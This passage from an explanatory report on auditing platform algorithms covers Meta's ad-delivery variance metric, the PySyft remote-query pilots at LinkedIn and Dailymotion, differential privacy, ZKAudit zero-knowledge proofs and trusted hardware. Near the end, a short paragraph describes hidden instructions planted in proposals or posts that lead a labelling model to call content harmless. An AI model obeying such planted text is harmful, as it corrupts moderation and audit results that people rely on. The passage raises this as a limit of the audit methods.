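This agrees with Meta's reports but doesn't fully confirm them. Imana and colleagues couldn't see the eligible audience's impressions, so they estimated its shares from the average delivery of the ads with the system switched on. Those ads would be close to their own average even if they all missed the true shares by the same amount.

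The experiment also measured reach and cost, which Guidehouse had no data on. With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.0% more. In four of the six comparisons that used the hair-product ad, both demographic groups saw less of it. Meta had narrowed the gap partly by showing the ad to fewer people in the group that had been seeing more of it, without a matching increase for the other group.

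The settlement allows this because of how it defines variance. The measure counts impressions, not people, so if the eligible audience is half women, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman has a variance of zero. It also counts every ad equally, whatever its size. The target for race lets 19% of ads exceed a variance of 10%, and those could be the largest ads. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads from 2024, Imana and colleagues found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta exempted large ads, and Guidehouse could have checked by breaking its results down by size.

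A measure for a feed could easily have the same flaw. Suppose a platform agreed that self-harm videos would make up no more than 1 in 1,000 recommendations on 99% of teenagers' accounts. It could meet that target even if self-harm videos made up 1 in 10 recommendations on the remaining 1%. The target would leave out the teenagers the claim is about, so it would need a separate limit for the accounts with the highest exposure.

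Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but without published targets. Imana and colleagues ran the same ad for the hair product under each label and with no label. Black users received 43–44% of its impressions when it was labelled a housing ad, 55–60% when it was labelled a job or credit ad, and 60–65% when it had no label. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, but the system changed delivery much more for housing, where Meta had to meet targets under court oversight. That oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026.

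### Sending a question to the company's data

Guidehouse could only recalculate figures that Meta had chosen to compile. In the Christchurch Call pilots, outside researchers wrote the calculations themselves. The Christchurch Call is a group of governments and technology companies formed to fight terrorist content online after the 2019 attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. In September 2022 it launched a project on algorithms. The OECD's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* lists the partners as the governments of New Zealand and the United States, Twitter, Microsoft, and OpenMined, which supplied the software. Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined.

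RNZ (2022) reported that Vijaya Gadde, Twitter's head of legal, policy and trust, called the work "a key building block" for research on amplification. Elon Musk bought the company the following month. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists a collaboration with Twitter among the 2023 pilots, but the published findings come from Dailymotion and Microsoft's LinkedIn.

OpenMined's program, PySyft, kept the data on the company's servers throughout:

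1. The company put a log of recommendations on a server and gave researchers synthetic data, made-up records with the same structure.
2. A researcher wrote an analysis and tried it out on the synthetic data.
3. The researcher sent the program to the company for approval.
4. The program ran on the real log.
5. The researcher received the result, with noise added where the company required it, but never saw the records.

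Four outside researchers worked this way, according to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the British government's website. LinkedIn's log had about 70 million rows, each recording the post at the top of one user's feed in one session, according to OpenDP, which makes the software that added the noise.

### How much the noise hides

LinkedIn required differential privacy, which limits how much any answer can depend on one person. Take two logs, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except for one person's records. For any set of possible answers *S*, the noisy calculation must satisfy

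P(answer from *D* is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(answer from *D′* is in *S*)

If ε is small, the two probabilities are almost equal, so an answer reveals almost nothing about whether that person was in the log. Each query uses up some ε, and LinkedIn's data managers set the total a researcher may use, called the privacy budget.

For a simple count, the usual method adds random noise with a standard deviation of √2 × *k*/ε, where *k* is the largest number of rows one person can contribute and ε is the share of the privacy budget assigned to that count. If a researcher divides a budget of 1 equally among ten counts and each person contributes at most one row, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 14. If one person can contribute 20 rows, it is about 283.

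In a log of 70 million rows, something that happens once in 1,000 rows appears about 70,000 times, so noise of 283 hardly matters. But the same noise can make a small count useless, such as the 200 times teenagers in one region received a particular kind of video. Companies can reduce the noise by capping the rows counted per person, but a cap discards data about the heaviest users. If harmful posts are concentrated in those users' feeds, the audit will undercount them.

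### What the pilots found

The researchers studied how LinkedIn distributed job advertisements among industries and how Dailymotion's algorithms treated suggestive videos. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly.

That figure would have been hard to get from outside, but it is of little use for judging safety. A few videos are far more popular than the rest on any video site, and finding out whether the algorithm increases the imbalance would require comparing it with another way of choosing videos. LinkedIn had also logged only the top post in each session, which ruled out questions about lower posts before anyone could submit them.

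The pilots went well beyond a laboratory demonstration by showing that two companies would let outsiders' code run on real logs from live platforms. But the findings depend on trust in the companies, because a researcher who never sees the records can't easily notice that some are missing. For example, Facebook left half of its US users out of the Social Science One data. Comparing the log with feeds that volunteers had saved would help, but only in aggregate, because the noise that hides each person's data also hides whether a particular volunteer's data is included.

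The company could also refuse a query. In the EU, a regulator could prevent this by choosing remote queries as the secure environment for a vetted researcher's project and setting the terms itself.

### Proving a result about a secret model

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the company's calculation. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly on secret data, without revealing anything about the data beyond the result. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, a system that applies such proofs to recommenders and image classifiers.

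It starts with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The company combines its model's learned parameters with a secret random number, calculates a hash of the combination and publishes the hash. Nobody can recover the parameters from it. The company also can't swap in other parameters later, because they would produce a different hash. The whole audit goes as follows:

1. The company publishes commitments to its training data.
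2. It trains the model, taking the examples in an order set by a public source of random numbers, and produces proofs that it followed the training procedure at every step.
3. It publishes those proofs with a commitment to the finished parameters.
4. An auditor sends a function to calculate, such as a post's position among 600 others.
5. The company calculates the function privately. It publishes the answer and a proof that the answer came from the committed data and parameters.
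6. Anyone can check the proof, without the company's help.

To make a proof, the software turns the computation into equations between whole numbers. Division is an example. To prove that *b* is *a* divided by *c*, rounded to the nearest whole number, the company shows that it knows a remainder *r* for which

2*a* + *c* = 2*c* × *b* + *r*, with 0 ≤ *r* < 2*c*

For 18 ÷ 5 = 3.6, the equation is 36 + 5 = 10 × 4 + 1, so *b* must be 4. Earlier systems rounded down to 3. These small errors matter in a neural network because it repeats such steps many times. Rounding to the nearest whole number raised the accuracy of three image models by about 10 to 11 percentage points.

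The software then encodes all the equations as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so if a company has cheated anywhere, a check at a point chosen at random from a very large range will almost certainly expose it. This is why checking is so much faster than proving. In one setting of the recommender experiment, proving a training step on a single example took 10.49 seconds and checking it took 6.3 milliseconds.

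### The recommender experiments and their cost

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried ZKAudit on the MovieLens film ratings, with a small model based on one of Facebook's published designs. The training data had 6,040 users, 3,706 films and 900,188 ratings. They ran two kinds of audit.

A "censorship audit" estimates how high the model ranks a given item among all the items it could recommend. The company scores the item and a random sample of others, and proves that the scores are correct. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sample of at least ln(2/δ) / (2*t*²) items keeps the probability of an error of *t* or more at or below δ. With δ = 0.1, this gives 600 items for an error of 5 percentage points and 14,979 for 1 point.

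A "counterfactual audit" measures how changing the model's inputs or training settings affects its recommendations. The company has to train the model twice and prove that it did both runs as claimed.

| Audit | Work to prove | Cost of computing the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Item's rank, to within 5 points | 600 items | $0.42 |
| Item's rank, to within 1 point | 14,979 items | $10.59 |
| Effect of a change | Two training runs | $8,456 |

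Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the last figure with the $13 million that the average S&P 500 company pays for a financial audit. The comparison makes the method look cheaper than it would be for a platform, because the model was tiny. One proved training run cost about half a cent per rating. At that rate, proving training on a billion examples would cost about $4.7 million, and a platform's much larger model would raise the cost of every example. Proving how a feed was ranked would also be expensive. X scores around 1,700 candidates to fill a feed, so even at the MovieLens price of 0.07 cents an item, proving one refresh of one user's feed would cost about $1.20.

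The name "censorship audit" also overstates what these proofs can show. A proof that the model ranks a post near the bottom doesn't show why, and people may simply dislike the post. Even if the model provably ranks a post near the top, users may never have seen it, since a filter outside the model could have removed it. An auditor would need proofs for the filters as well.

ZKAudit's designers acknowledge that it reveals the model's architecture, though not its parameters, and that it can't detect tampering with the training data. If a company deleted every complaint about a type of video before committing to its data, all the later proofs would still be valid.

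### Proofs and protected hardware in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly established where such proofs are practical. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that full zero-knowledge proofs suit audits on demand, where a company must answer a particular question and others may want to recheck the evidence later. It recommends protected hardware where the parties are willing to trust the chips, and favors proving only a sample of decisions when they come in a high-volume stream. A full proof would therefore suit a regulator's question about one claim, while sampling would suit continuous checks on a feed.

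Proofs remain "computationally prohibitive" for language models with tens of billions of parameters, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). That probably rules them out for the Grok labels that X's filters can act on.

Protected hardware is the alternative that takes less computation. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, known as a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's owner can't read or alter. Before the program starts, the chip calculates a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider who receives this signed statement, or attestation, can tell which program produced a result. In an attestable audit, the company loads its model and the auditor's tests into the sealed area, and the chip certifies that the scores came from running these tests on this model and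 that nobody changed them.

The hash is useful only if the auditor knows which program it belongs to, so someone trusted still has to read the source code and build it independently, just as they would when comparing builds to check deployment match. The outsider also has to trust the chip's design and its manufacturer, whereas a zero-knowledge proof depends only on standard cryptographic assumptions. Security researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips. Some of these attacks require physical access to the machine, which the company being audited usually has because it owns the machine.

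Neither method protects a model from misleading input. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* deals with applicants who hide instructions to the model in their proposals. Users of a social platform could do the same in posts that a language model labels. The chip would then correctly certify that the approved model had labeled a post harmless, even if hidden instructions caused it to do so.

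### Tying a proof to the live feed

A valid proof about a committed model is no use if the platform runs a different one. Attestation could address this directly if the servers that rank users' posts ran on protected hardware and issued statements continuously. Auditors would then have to check that every server took part and that no later step changed the order of the posts.

An auditor could use zero-knowledge proofs to check real feeds. Each day the platform would publish a commitment to its models, ranking weights and other settings, and volunteers would save the feeds they saw. The auditor would later pick some of the saved feeds at random, and the platform would have to prove that the committed system produced them. If the platform had used a different system for a tenth of its feeds, 29 checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those feeds.

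The platform would still supply the inputs, including each volunteer's history and the pool of candidate posts. Volunteers could confirm their own likes and follows but not the pool, so a platform could bury a post by leaving it out of the pool and still truthfully prove that it had ranked the others correctly. To prevent that, the proof would also have to cover how the pool was retrieved from a committed list of every post on the service. No large social platform appears to have tried either method on its feed.
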